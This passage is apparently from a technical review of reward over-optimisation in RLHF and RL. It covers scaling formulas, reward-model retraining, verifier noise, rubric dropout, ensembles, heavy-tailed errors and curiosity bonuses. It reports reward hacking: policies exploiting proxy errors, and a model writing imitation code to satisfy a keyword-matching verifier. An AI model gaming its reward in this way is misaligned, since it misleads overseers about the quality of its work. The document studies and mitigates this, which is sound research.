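best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n, which they settled on using data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. In both formulas, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets the strength of the effect that eventually turns the curve down. Larger reward models had a smaller β.

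Gao and colleagues relate these coefficients to the four variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, and they read the difference between its slope and α as regressional error. They attribute β mostly to extremal error, because the policy's answers drift away from the reward model's training data. They expect causal error to look much like regressional error in their results. They think their models were too weak to cause adversarial error by deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warn that the formulas may break down for models that can.

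This mapping is an interpretation, since no experiment separated the variants. It rests partly on the fall in the gold score, which normally distributed noise alone could not cause, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with some other distribution might. A policy with 6 billion parameters also reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This fits the extremal reading, in which the limit depends on the range where the reward model is accurate and not on the policy's skill at exploiting it. However, they compared only these two sizes.

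The formulas also yield a forecast for retraining. Suppose the developer splits a journey of length d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. For example, let α = 1 and β = 0.5. A single round that reaches d = 7.39, or about 55 nats, ends with its gold score back at 0. Four rounds of d = 1.85 (3.4 nats) each end with a gold score of 5.12.

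The gain comes entirely from the β term. Retraining leaves the α term unchanged, so on this reading it reduces extremal error but not regressional error. The forecast can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because ln k grows without limit. Part of the problem is that the reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0. Gao and colleagues doubt that the formula holds there, and dividing the distance into more rounds makes the forecast depend more on that part of the curve.

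In the same experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle sooner, but the gold score at a given distance did not measurably improve. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. Such a penalty only picks a point on the existing curve, whereas retraining the proxy may produce a better curve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for a developer who has only the penalty. Unless the reference policy or the proxy is already good, a strong penalty limits how good the result can be, and a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy's errors.

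### Four rounds of retraining

Three years later, Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment that Gao and colleagues had only forecast. Each round went as follows:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair.
3. The researchers combined the new labels with those from earlier rounds, in one of several ways.
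4. They trained a new proxy reward model on the result, always from the same initial checkpoint.
5. They trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxy reward models 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of each variation, with eight random seeds in nearly every case, and tested the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions. They weighted the KL penalty at only 0.0001, which let the policy move far from its reference with little loss of reward. At a distance of 200 nats, the penalty was just 0.02.

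In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the policy's divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original checkpoint each round but trained against retrained reward models kept a positive gold score even at high divergence.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. But the pooled reward model had four times as much data by the last round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresher labels from the effect of more labels. The number of labels could matter a lot, because Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and a single round here supplied 1,000. The threshold may well differ for these models.

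The variation that used only the latest 1,000 labels is a better test of freshness, because it had no more data than the first round. It also avoided the collapse, but it was run with four seeds, while the other variations had eight. A control that trained the reward model on 4,000 labels, all from the original policy's answers, would have helped.

These policies moved a long way before the gold model labelled their outputs, whereas the policy in the tangent example took short steps. Training then restarted from the beginning, using those labels. The same approach works in the example if the proxy is flexible enough. Suppose the policy runs to s = 5, where the goal is measured as −15. Only one quadratic curve passes through that point and also has height 0 and slope 2 at s = 0, and it is 2s − s², the goal itself. A policy that restarts from 0 and stops at the peak of this curve lands on s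 = 1. So a developer can tolerate long moves if the proxy keeps the information from earlier rounds and the policy can go back. If the proxy has to be a straight line through the two points, it slopes downwards and the restarted policy never leaves 0.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in the fourth under every variation. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of proxy scores with that of gold scores. In every round, the two distributions drifted apart again at high divergence, which the averages partly hid. The levelling off doesn't show that retraining had hit a barrier, because the 2022 forecast also predicts diminishing returns. With d held fixed, the second round adds 0.69βd to the gold score, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The comparison is loose, because the forecast assumes that each round continues from the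 last.

The runs that continued from the last round's policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model kept improving in the runs that restarted. Wolf and colleagues blame this on a loss of entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become so alike that training had little variation to use. They also tried starting each round from weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights. This improved steadily on average, but the worst seeds still did not recover. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds, which is mainly a way to reduce noise, gave no clear advantage over using only the newest.

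Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it gives back the same reward model. Known results guarantee convergence to such a point under several conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers, which is often not true with PPO. It is also not true of the tangent line with steps of 3. Near s = 1, the policy moves up to about 4 if the slope is just above zero and down to 0 if it is just below. Even if retraining converges, the stable reward model is as accurate as it can be only on the answers the policy gives, and it may still underrate better answers that the policy never tries.

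### When retraining reinforces the error

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that a policy can make the next reward model worse by exploiting the current one's blind spots, because the next model is then trained largely on the exploitative answers.

They first show this in a simulation where the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and the goal was a narrow peak. The reward model was a small neural network trained on the 50 most recent samples, and each of the 4,000 iterations added five new ones. Ordinary retraining moved the policy towards the peak and then let it drift away, even though every label was exact. This drift was particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the goal, and a larger network could help substantially. One plausible explanation is that a small network trained on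 just the latest samples can fit them only by losing what it had learned about other parts of the space. That would agree with the success of pooled labels in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

The proposed remedy adjusts an answer's reward to account for how labelling that answer would change the reward model. If the reward model overrates an answer, an accurate label will lower its score later, so the correction lowers it now. Gauthier and colleagues tested this on a language model with about 1 billion parameters, with a second language model supplying the preferences. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, a third model preferred the corrected policy's answer 440 times and the answer from ordinary retraining 256 times, with 121 ties.

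That version consulted the source of preferences while choosing among answers, so some of its lead may come from having more information about the goal. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. More importantly, neither comparison included a policy trained on a fixed reward model. The results suggest that ordinary retraining can be improved, but they don't show that it is worse than no retraining. The experiment was also small and used simulated labels. It does not repeat the comparison by Wolf and colleagues at a larger scale, so it remains unclear how far their result applies to large models and human raters.

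### Proxies that leave something out

Gao and colleagues note that their extremal failures resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the proxy is wrong because it omits attributes that people care about. If a robot optimises such a proxy until the world settles into a fixed state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

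Their guarantee for repeated updates relies on the same arithmetic as the tangent line. If the person follows their recipe and builds the proxy from the J most sensitive attributes, a small move of size h increases utility in proportion to h, while the errors from curvature are proportional to h². Any efficient increase in the proxy therefore also increases utility within some neighbourhood of the current state. If the robot's top speed multiplied by the time between updates is less than the radius of that neighbourhood, utility increases over every interval.

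The guarantee can lapse well before the optimum if the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal. The content recommender example starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, where ad revenue and engagement quality are equally scarce and therefore equally sensitive. If the proxy is revenue alone, the robot might take resources from quality and finish at 1.41, 0, 7 and 7. Total utility would then fall from 16 to 15.41, even though the person chose the proxy with perfect information about the current state.

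Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by requiring the robot to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. At each update, the person now builds the proxy from the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the recommender example, the robot can then raise revenue only by lowering diversity or well-being, and the total rises to 18 and then to its maximum of 20, as in the favourable case earlier. They prove that this procedure always converges to an optimal state.

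This is a lot to require, as they acknowledge. A developer who trains a language model for correctness would have to keep its tone, candour and readability fixed, even though the reward measures none of them. In practice, re-estimation can help with an omitted attribute only after raters notice its decline and it shows up in their labels.

### Moving the leash without moving the proxy

Resetting the reference supplies no new labels, so it can undo the protection given by the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the tangent example, suppose the developer keeps the proxy at M = 2s and subtracts a penalty of (s − r)², where r is the reference. With r = 0, the penalised objective is 2s − s², which happens to equal the goal, and the policy stops at s = 1. If the developer then resets the reference to 1, the policy moves to 2. Three more resets take it to 3, 4 and 5. Over the four resets,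 the goal falls from 1 to 0, −3, −8 and −15. If the developer had redrawn the tangent line at s = 1 during the first reset, its slope would have been 0 and the policy would have stayed at 1.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how effective resets can be. They study how many answers a policy must write, on average, before it produces one with the highest possible reward. In their example, the starting model needs at most six, but a basic reinforcement learning algorithm with a fixed reference makes the number grow exponentially large, even as the average reward rises. Training then stalls for a very long time. Regular resets, combined with a strong penalty in each round, avoid the stall and still lead to the highest reward.

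The analysis takes the reward as given, so reaching its maximum counts as success. But if the reward is a proxy that is accurate only near the original reference, the same efficiency moves the policy to where the proxy is most misleading.

But in the experiment described earlier, in which resets beat a schedule of weaker penalties, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that the resets led the policy to flatter regions of the reward, where a small change to the policy makes little difference to its score. The reward model was also more accurate there. The theoretical argument is that true quality should change smoothly between similar answers, so a reward model that scores two similar answers very differently must be wrong about at least one. Flat regions contain fewer such pairs. Penalising steepness directly worked better than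 resets.

So resets don't necessarily increase over-optimisation. They can help when the reward model's errors are sharp peaks. They don't help with smooth errors, and the paper acknowledges that its argument doesn't rule out regions where the reward is flat but incorrect. For example, the line M = 2s has no sharp peaks, but it is still wrong by 25 at s = 5.

### Cliffs

So far we have assumed that the goal curves gradually, but in a change of regime it drops suddenly. Suppose the goal equals s up to s = 2 and s − 10 beyond, and the developer refreshes the proxy after every step of 0.5. Every refresh through s = 2 shows perfect agreement between proxy and goal. The next step takes the policy to 2.5, where the goal is −7.5. With steps of 0.01, the first step past 2 would have taken the goal to −7.99. Shorter steps reduce the damage from curvature, because the error shrinks with the square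 of the step, but they don't make a sudden drop any smaller and only add more refreshes that show agreement before it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees exclude such cases because they assume that utility is a smooth function of the state. Utility may not be smooth in real training. Gao and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues that found abrupt transitions in some reinforcement learning environments.

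Some signals may quickly reveal a sudden drop in true reward. In one run reported in *Gradient Regularization*, a small model learned grade-school maths from the verdicts of a language-model judge, and the gradient of its objective grew sharply as the true reward collapsed. A developer watching the gradient could perhaps have stopped the run, but the gradient rose during the collapse and would not have predicted it.

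The harm from a late discovery depends on whether the developer can reverse the step. If the policy's answers went only to a scorer, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, add the bad answers to the reward model's training data and continue. The restarts in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues did roughly this. In the runs without restarts, the policy had to recover from the state it had reached. If the policy was acting on real systems, restoring a checkpoint won't bring back a deleted file or recall a message.

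A developer can sometimes let a policy cross the boundary in a setting where this does little harm. Before training the policy that matters, the developer could train a disposable copy much further in a sandbox and have raters label its outputs. The proxy could then be fitted to observations from beyond the boundary, provided that the sandbox reproduces the same sharp drop in true value.

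## Regressional Goodhart: noise that can be redrawn and error that persists

A proxy can mislead even in the region where it was fitted, because choosing answers by a noisy score favours those whose scores the noise has raised. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect and say that it "cannot be avoided", since any inexact metric diverges from the goal in the tail. Their claim is about one metric at a time, whereas an adaptive objective uses a series of metrics. If the metrics' errors differ, the loss from this effect can shrink, and the errors they share determine how far.

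### Splitting the error

Suppose the proxy is

M = G + B + X,

where B is an error that every version of the proxy shares and X is an error peculiar to one version. The raters' fondness for padding would belong to B. The reward model's random starting weights, or the luck of which comparisons ended up in its training data, would contribute to X.

Let G, B and X be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances 1, 0.5 and 1. The proxy then has variance 2.5, and a state three standard deviations above the mean has a proxy score of 4.74. On average, 1.90 of that comes from the goal, 0.95 from B and 1.90 from X. Averaging the scores of several versions shrinks X but leaves B alone:

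| Proxy | Variance | Score at three standard deviations | Expected G | Expected B | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 2.5 | 4.74 | 1.90 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Average of ten versions | 1.6 | 3.79 | 2.37 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| Average of unlimited versions | 1.5 | 3.67 | 2.45 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Perfect proxy | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Ten versions raise the expected goal by 0.47. All further versions together add only 0.08, and the remaining 0.55 is out of reach because of B. With unlimited versions, the expected B also rises from 0.95 to 1.22. Some of the selection that used to fall on X therefore moves to the persistent error, but twice as much moves to the goal.

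A developer can estimate the selected noise by rescoring the chosen states with a new version. The states weren't chosen using the new X, so their average score drops from 4.74 to 2.85. Rescoring won't reveal the 0.95 that comes from B, because the new version shares it.

Redrawing the noise X requires no new evidence about the goal. The redraws also needn't respond to the learner, so switching between reward models on a fixed schedule would work as well. Correcting the persistent error B requires information from outside the shared source of error.

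### Why one scorer's noise builds up

A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, so its X is as persistent as B for as long as the developer keeps that model.

A simple training rule multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(0.1 · M) at every update, then rescales the probabilities. After 20 updates with one scorer, the total factor is exp(2M). With the variances above, the average G has risen by 2, B by 1 and X by 2. If each update uses a new scorer instead, G and B rise by the same amounts, but the average noise of the 20 scorers rises by only 0.1. The policy also ends up 3.1 nats from its starting point instead of 5, so the same improvement in G uses less of the distance over which the proxy is reliable.

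In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by adding deliberate faults to an accurate verifier. They trained two small language models on sums with decimals. Each sum appeared only once, so a random fault never favoured the same answer twice. Flipping 20% or 50% of the verdicts on either correct or incorrect answers mostly just delayed training.

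A verifier that accepted any answer containing a certain keyword did far more damage. When the keyword was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports an accuracy of 0.6% after this training, compared with 85.6% with the clean verifier. When the keyword was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the policy could open with that word and still do the sum correctly.

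Egashira and colleagues then alternated the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it at every other step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the keyword. Accurate evidence about the goal can therefore outweigh a persistent error, but a severe enough error requires a lot of such evidence.

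Random verifier errors also weaken the learning signal. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer earns the reward 80% of the time and a wrong one 10%, so the expected gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a maths benchmark with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though the expected gap was still 0.4 and, according to the simple theory, learning should only have slowed.

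If the error rates are known, the training algorithm can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the correction adaptive by using a small appeals process to estimate the rate of wrongly rejected answers during training. Gupta and Joshi report that this adaptive correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. In another study, the same kind of correction failed when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Training exploits errors that favour particular answers, and an error rate doesn't show which answers those are.

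### Dropping criteria at random

A developer can easily vary a rubric-based proxy by leaving out different criteria at each step. *Rubric Dropout* tests this on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided gold scores on separate benchmarks.

Without dropout, the largest medical model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Over steps 400 to 600, the gold score averaged 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with dropout, which removed about half the criteria at each step. On science, the averages were 50.4% and 57.4%. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The science model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it.

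The split into B and X doesn't predict this gain. Averaged over the random subsets, the reward ranks answers as the full rubric does, so dropout adds noise to a fixed proxy instead of removing noise from it. *Rubric Dropout* tentatively suggests that the added noise is larger for some advantages than for others. Suppose one answer beats its rivals by 4 points on a single heavily weighted criterion, and another beats them by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of removal, both advantages average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. Noise slows learning, so the model should be slower to learn a trick that satisfies one criterion than to learn all-round improvement.

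The training judge stays fixed, and most of its error persists with dropout. Averaged over the same steps, it accepted 40.4% of the medical criteria against the gold judge's verdict without dropout and 37.2% with it.

All but one configuration had a single run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria removed, which averaged 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in a second, against 23.2% without dropout. The second run therefore did not reproduce the reported 3-point gain at that size. The 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from one run per condition.

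Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because a trick still earns reward if any copy remains. If three criteria state the same requirement, removing each independently with probability one half eliminates the requirement only one time in eight. *Block dropout* removes the three together, so the requirement disappears half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons. However, the 2.8 comes from the medical model with repeated runs and compares only the later run of each method. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

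The experiments also included POW3R, an adaptive alternative that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most among the current answers. Its gold score averaged 27.0%, compared with 28.2% with no intervention, but repeated runs differed too much to conclude much from that gap. Still, POW3R bases its weights only on the policy's behaviour, and answers may vary because the policy is halfway through learning a trick. Some curiosity bonuses come to favour noise in a similar way.

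### Several reward models at once

A developer can also average over X by running several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) was an early study of this approach. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the study's conservative versions used the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward or accounted for the variance between scores.

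The benefit depends on how much the models differ. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two kinds of reward-model ensemble. In the first, the members had different random seeds from the start of pretraining, the long initial stage on general text. In the second, they differed only in the seed for the final training on preferences. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the first generalised better, presumably because redrawing the pretraining seed turns some of B into X. The policy still exploited errors that all the members shared. Wolf and colleagues' attempt to average reward models across successive rounds gave no clear advantage, possibly for the same reason.

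Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic for J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation ρ. The ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the illustration above, B makes up a third of the total error variance, so ρ = 1/3. Ten versions are then worth 2.5 independent ones, and no number of versions is worth more than 3. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine frontier models, used as judges, carried about two effective votes. In this formula that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, at which even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3 judges.

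A training objective that adapts to disagreement between judges, for example by collecting new human labels wherever their scores diverge, will tend to miss errors that all the judges share, such as overrating padding. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, because the same scores would arise if the judges were right and the answers really were that good. They also cite earlier work in which choosing examples for labelling by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random.

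Their own test used five judges and a weak model that solved only 3% of its school maths problems. Using the judges' average score to choose among 32 attempts at each problem gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the test problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways to combine the scores, including taking the lowest, did not clearly beat the plain average. The modest gain is about what the correlation formula predicts, but the test covered only one weak model and 120 problems, so much remains uncertain.

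### When the error has a heavy tail

So far the noise has been normally distributed, which makes extreme errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the conclusions change when large errors are more common, even if the error is independent of the goal.

Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that it averages 0.5 before selection, and the error is exponential with mean 0.5. Harder selection raises the average goal until the threshold reaches 1, after which the average stays at 0.66 however high the threshold goes. This happens because the expected excess of an exponential error over any level it has passed is always the same, so above 1 a higher score gives no further information about the goal.

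Now suppose the error follows a *power law*, so that it is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)⁴. Among states with M above 1.1, the average G is 0.95. Above 2 it falls to 0.71, and above 10 it is 0.54, hardly better than choosing at random. Nearly every state that clears such a high threshold does so because of a huge error, and an error that large is almost as likely to lift a bad state over the threshold as a good one. A state with G = 1 is 16 times as likely to clear a threshold of 2 as a state with G = 0, but only 1.5 times as likely to clear 10.

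Independent noise with a heavy tail can also make the goal fall, so a falling goal is not always a sign of extremal failure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that under such errors, even a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and goal makes it risky to select more narrowly than the top 14%. But even with heavy-tailed errors, the proxy becomes a better guide at the extremes if good outcomes have a still heavier tail.

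Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes mainly by what happens to the average goal. In the *benign* form, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears but the average goal still rises to its maximum, as with normal noise. In the *weak* form, the average goal stays at least a fixed amount below its maximum. In the *strong* form, it falls to its minimum. The power-law example is weak by these definitions, since the average goal returns to 0.5. The 2024 paper called it strong because the correlation turns negative.

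Their example of the strong form drops the assumption of independence and makes large errors most likely where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before selection, but in one version of the example it averages about 0.01 among states whose proxy exceeds ten times the smallest possible error. The error systematically favours bad states, so it is no longer noise in the ordinary sense.

Redrawing helps against heavy tails only if the tail belongs to X, and the method of combining scores then matters more than it did with normal noise. In the power-law example, one scorer's error exceeds 1 with probability 1 in 10,000. For the average of five independent scorers, the probability is roughly one in a million, because a single enormous error can still push the average above 1. The median error exceeds 1 only if at least three scorers have errors that large on the same answer, which has a probability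 of about one in a hundred billion. If all five scorers share the heavy-tailed error, taking the median gives no more protection than using one scorer.

Pass-or-fail verifiers and rubric scores between 0 and 1 cannot produce very large errors, but a reward model's output often has no upper limit. The usual KL penalty may not protect against errors in that case. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. They also call for measurements of how common heavy tails are in practice, which would show how far to trust calculations that assume normal noise.

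### The validation score is noisy too

A developer who adapts the reward will often judge whether a change helped by a validation score, such as accuracy on 500 held-out questions. At an accuracy near 50%, that score has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If the developer trains 20 equally good versions and their errors on the set are independent, the highest-scoring one is expected to score about 4.2 points above the average by luck alone.

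Afrin and Shihab's bound covers this case. When someone picks the best of K candidates by a score whose error is roughly normal with variance v, the score overstates the winner's true value by an average of at most √(2v ln K). The bound is 2.4 standard errors for 20 candidates and grows very slowly with K.

Making the changes one after another is riskier. Suppose the developer tries 20 adjustments to the reward in sequence and keeps each one that raises the validation score. If none has any real effect, but each moves the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point, the score rises by 0.4 points per adjustment on average. After 20 adjustments it is 8 points higher, even though the policy is no better. Picking only the best adjustment would have produced an illusory gain of 1.9 points.

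Twenty yes-or-no decisions based on the validation data can lead to 2²⁰ different final versions, and setting K = 2²⁰ raises the bound from 2.4 to 5.3 standard errors. The bound grows like √k for k such decisions, but only like √(ln k) for k candidates listed in advance. Afrin and Shihab's theorem allows for adaptive search, but only if the errors stay well behaved given everything the search has seen so far. Repeated use of one validation set can violate this condition.

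The dropout experiments may contain a small example. Of the five rates tried on the largest medical model, removing half the criteria gave the best gold score, 2.0 points above no dropout. Two pairs of repeated runs at the smaller size suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between identical runs, though an estimate from four runs is very rough. With that much variation, the best of five equally good rates would score about 1.9 points above their common average by luck.

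The sceptic is right here that adaptation moves the problem, from selection on the reward model's noise to selection on the validation set's noise. But validation noise is often easier to control. Quadrupling the validation set halves its standard error, and using fresh questions for each decision stops the errors from accumulating. A developer can also ignore gains smaller than a preset margin and keep one set of questions untouched until all the decisions are final. None of these measures corrects an error that the training judge and the validation judge share, because a larger validation set then only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

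## Curiosity bonuses and curricula that come to favour noise

Averaging several reward models reduces noise because it cancels out differences between their scores. Some adaptive objectives instead reward uncertainty. A curiosity bonus rewards situations that the learner predicts badly, and many curricula favour tasks that the policy solves only some of the time. Early in training, most of that uncertainty comes from what the learner has yet to learn. Later, much of the remaining uncertainty is random, so the objective increasingly favours noise even though the environment is no noisier.

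### A bonus with two parts

Curiosity bonuses are mainly useful when the task reward is rare, as in a maze that pays only at the exit. The agent (a policy acting in an environment) has a second model, f, that predicts what it will observe next. If the agent sees x_t, takes action a_t and then sees x_{t+1}, a common bonus is the squared prediction error,

‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²,

where φ turns a raw image into a shorter list of features. Averaged over everything that could happen next, the bonus equals

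‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ̄‖² + Var(φ),

where φ̄ is the average of the next features, given x_t and a_t, and Var(φ) is their total variance around it. The first term is what the predictor still has to learn, and training can shrink it towards 0. The second is the environment's own randomness, which training can't reduce.

Suppose one room contains a machine that works in a regular way the agent doesn't yet understand, and the average squared error there is 4. Another room contains a screen of static, with an irreducible error of 1. At first the bonus for the machine is four times the bonus for the static. If every 100 visits to the machine halve the error there, the two bonuses are equal after 200 visits, and after 400 the static's bonus is four times the machine's. The static's share of the combined bonus has then risen from 20% to 80%. In the regressional formula, M = G + noise, M is the bonus and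 G is the learnable error, so learning reduces G but not the noise.

### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) first tried prediction-error curiosity without any task reward in 54 simulated environments. It did surprisingly well, and the better of two main versions collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that game designers arrange challenges so that novelty tends to coincide with progress. They saw no attraction to noise in these games, so they built an environment to test for it.

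The environment was a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. With the task reward alone, it did not find the goal in any trial. With a curiosity bonus added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

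One version of the bonus used features chosen to capture only what the agent can affect. These features should ignore a television that flickers by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that they fail when the agent can trigger the noise, as it can with a remote control.

Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem can also arise without true randomness, when the predictor is too simple, the learning algorithm is poor or the environment is partly hidden.

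*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a simpler test of the same problem, a 30 by 30 grid where the agent observes a pattern of 200 binary pixels in each cell. The patterns are predictable in one half of the grid, but in the other half the pixels change at random on every visit. Even the best possible predictor, which guesses 0.5 for each pixel, has an error of about 7.07 in the random half, so a prediction-error bonus persists there however long the agent trains. The test scores each agent by its predictor's error in the predictable half, so an agent that spends its visits in the random half should score badly.

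### What the remedies assume

The oldest remedy, which dates from 1991, is to reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error, instead of the error itself. In the two-room example, the bonus for watching the machine totals 2 over the first 100 visits, as the prediction error there falls from 4 to 2, while the bonus for watching the static is zero.

This assumes that the agent can measure progress accurately. Suppose the static produces normally distributed errors with variance 1, and the agent compares the average squared error over its last 50 visits with the average over the 50 before. The true change is 0, but the measured change has a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the bonus ignores negative changes, the agent still receives an average bonus of 0.11 from the static, more than it gets from a quiet room where the error really falls by 0.1. Progress also has to appear reasonably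 early, because a puzzle on which the agent makes no progress for the first 500 visits looks like static until then.

Another approach is to estimate the two parts of the error separately. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls uncertainty *epistemic* if more experience would reduce it and *aleatoric* if it comes from randomness in the environment. The agent could, for example, train its predictor to forecast the size of the random error, then subtract that forecast from the bonus. This assumes that the forecast includes only random error. But a predictor's errors alone don't show whether a sequence is random or follows a rule too hard for that predictor to learn, as the output of a good pseudorandom generator does. If the forecast includes error from such a rule, the agent may stop exploring something that a better predictor could learn.

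*Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) removes the effect of chance from the curiosity bonus after each outcome is known. Suppose the agent rolls a die and moves forward that many squares. It can't predict where it will land, but after landing it can infer the roll, and adding the roll to its starting position gives the landing square. If the bonus covers only the error that remains when the model is given the inferred roll, it disappears once the agent has learned this rule. For this to work, the agent must infer only the part of the outcome that was due to chance. If it could infer the landing square itself, that would explain every outcome, and the bonus would vanish before the agent had learned anything.

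Even a perfect version of any of these only makes the bonus track what the agent can learn, which may have little to do with the goal. For example, a television that repeats the same thousand hours of film is entirely learnable, so the bonus for learning it could keep an agent away from the exit for a long time.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Exploration is also a problem in training language models to reason, because often only the final answer earns a reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists intrinsic bonuses and curricula among the ways to encourage exploration.

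*CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds two curiosity signals to the reward for correct answers. The first is the *perplexity* of an answer, which is high when the policy gave its own words low probability. The second comes from a critic, a model that predicts how much reward the policy will get. The critic has several output heads that make separate predictions, and the bonus is the variance among those predictions. Dai, Song and colleagues conclude from their analysis that the perplexity bonus penalises overconfident errors and promotes variety among correct answers, and they link the critic's bonus to older bonuses for rarely visited situations.

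Perplexity and disagreement among the critic's heads should respond differently to noise. The logarithm of perplexity, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the policy's entropy per token (a word or piece of a word). On its own, a bonus for it would therefore favour a policy that picks tokens at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a policy would score ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats per token, and only the reward for correct answers stops training from moving towards it. Disagreement among the critic's heads should fade with experience, even on a question where the verdict is random and equally likely to be right or wrong. After enough examples, every head predicts 0.5, so the heads agree even though each new verdict is still unpredictable.

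*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also rewards improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty that stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the bonus. The penalty blocks the crudest way to earn the bonus, but it doesn't distinguish insights from mistakes when both are improbable.

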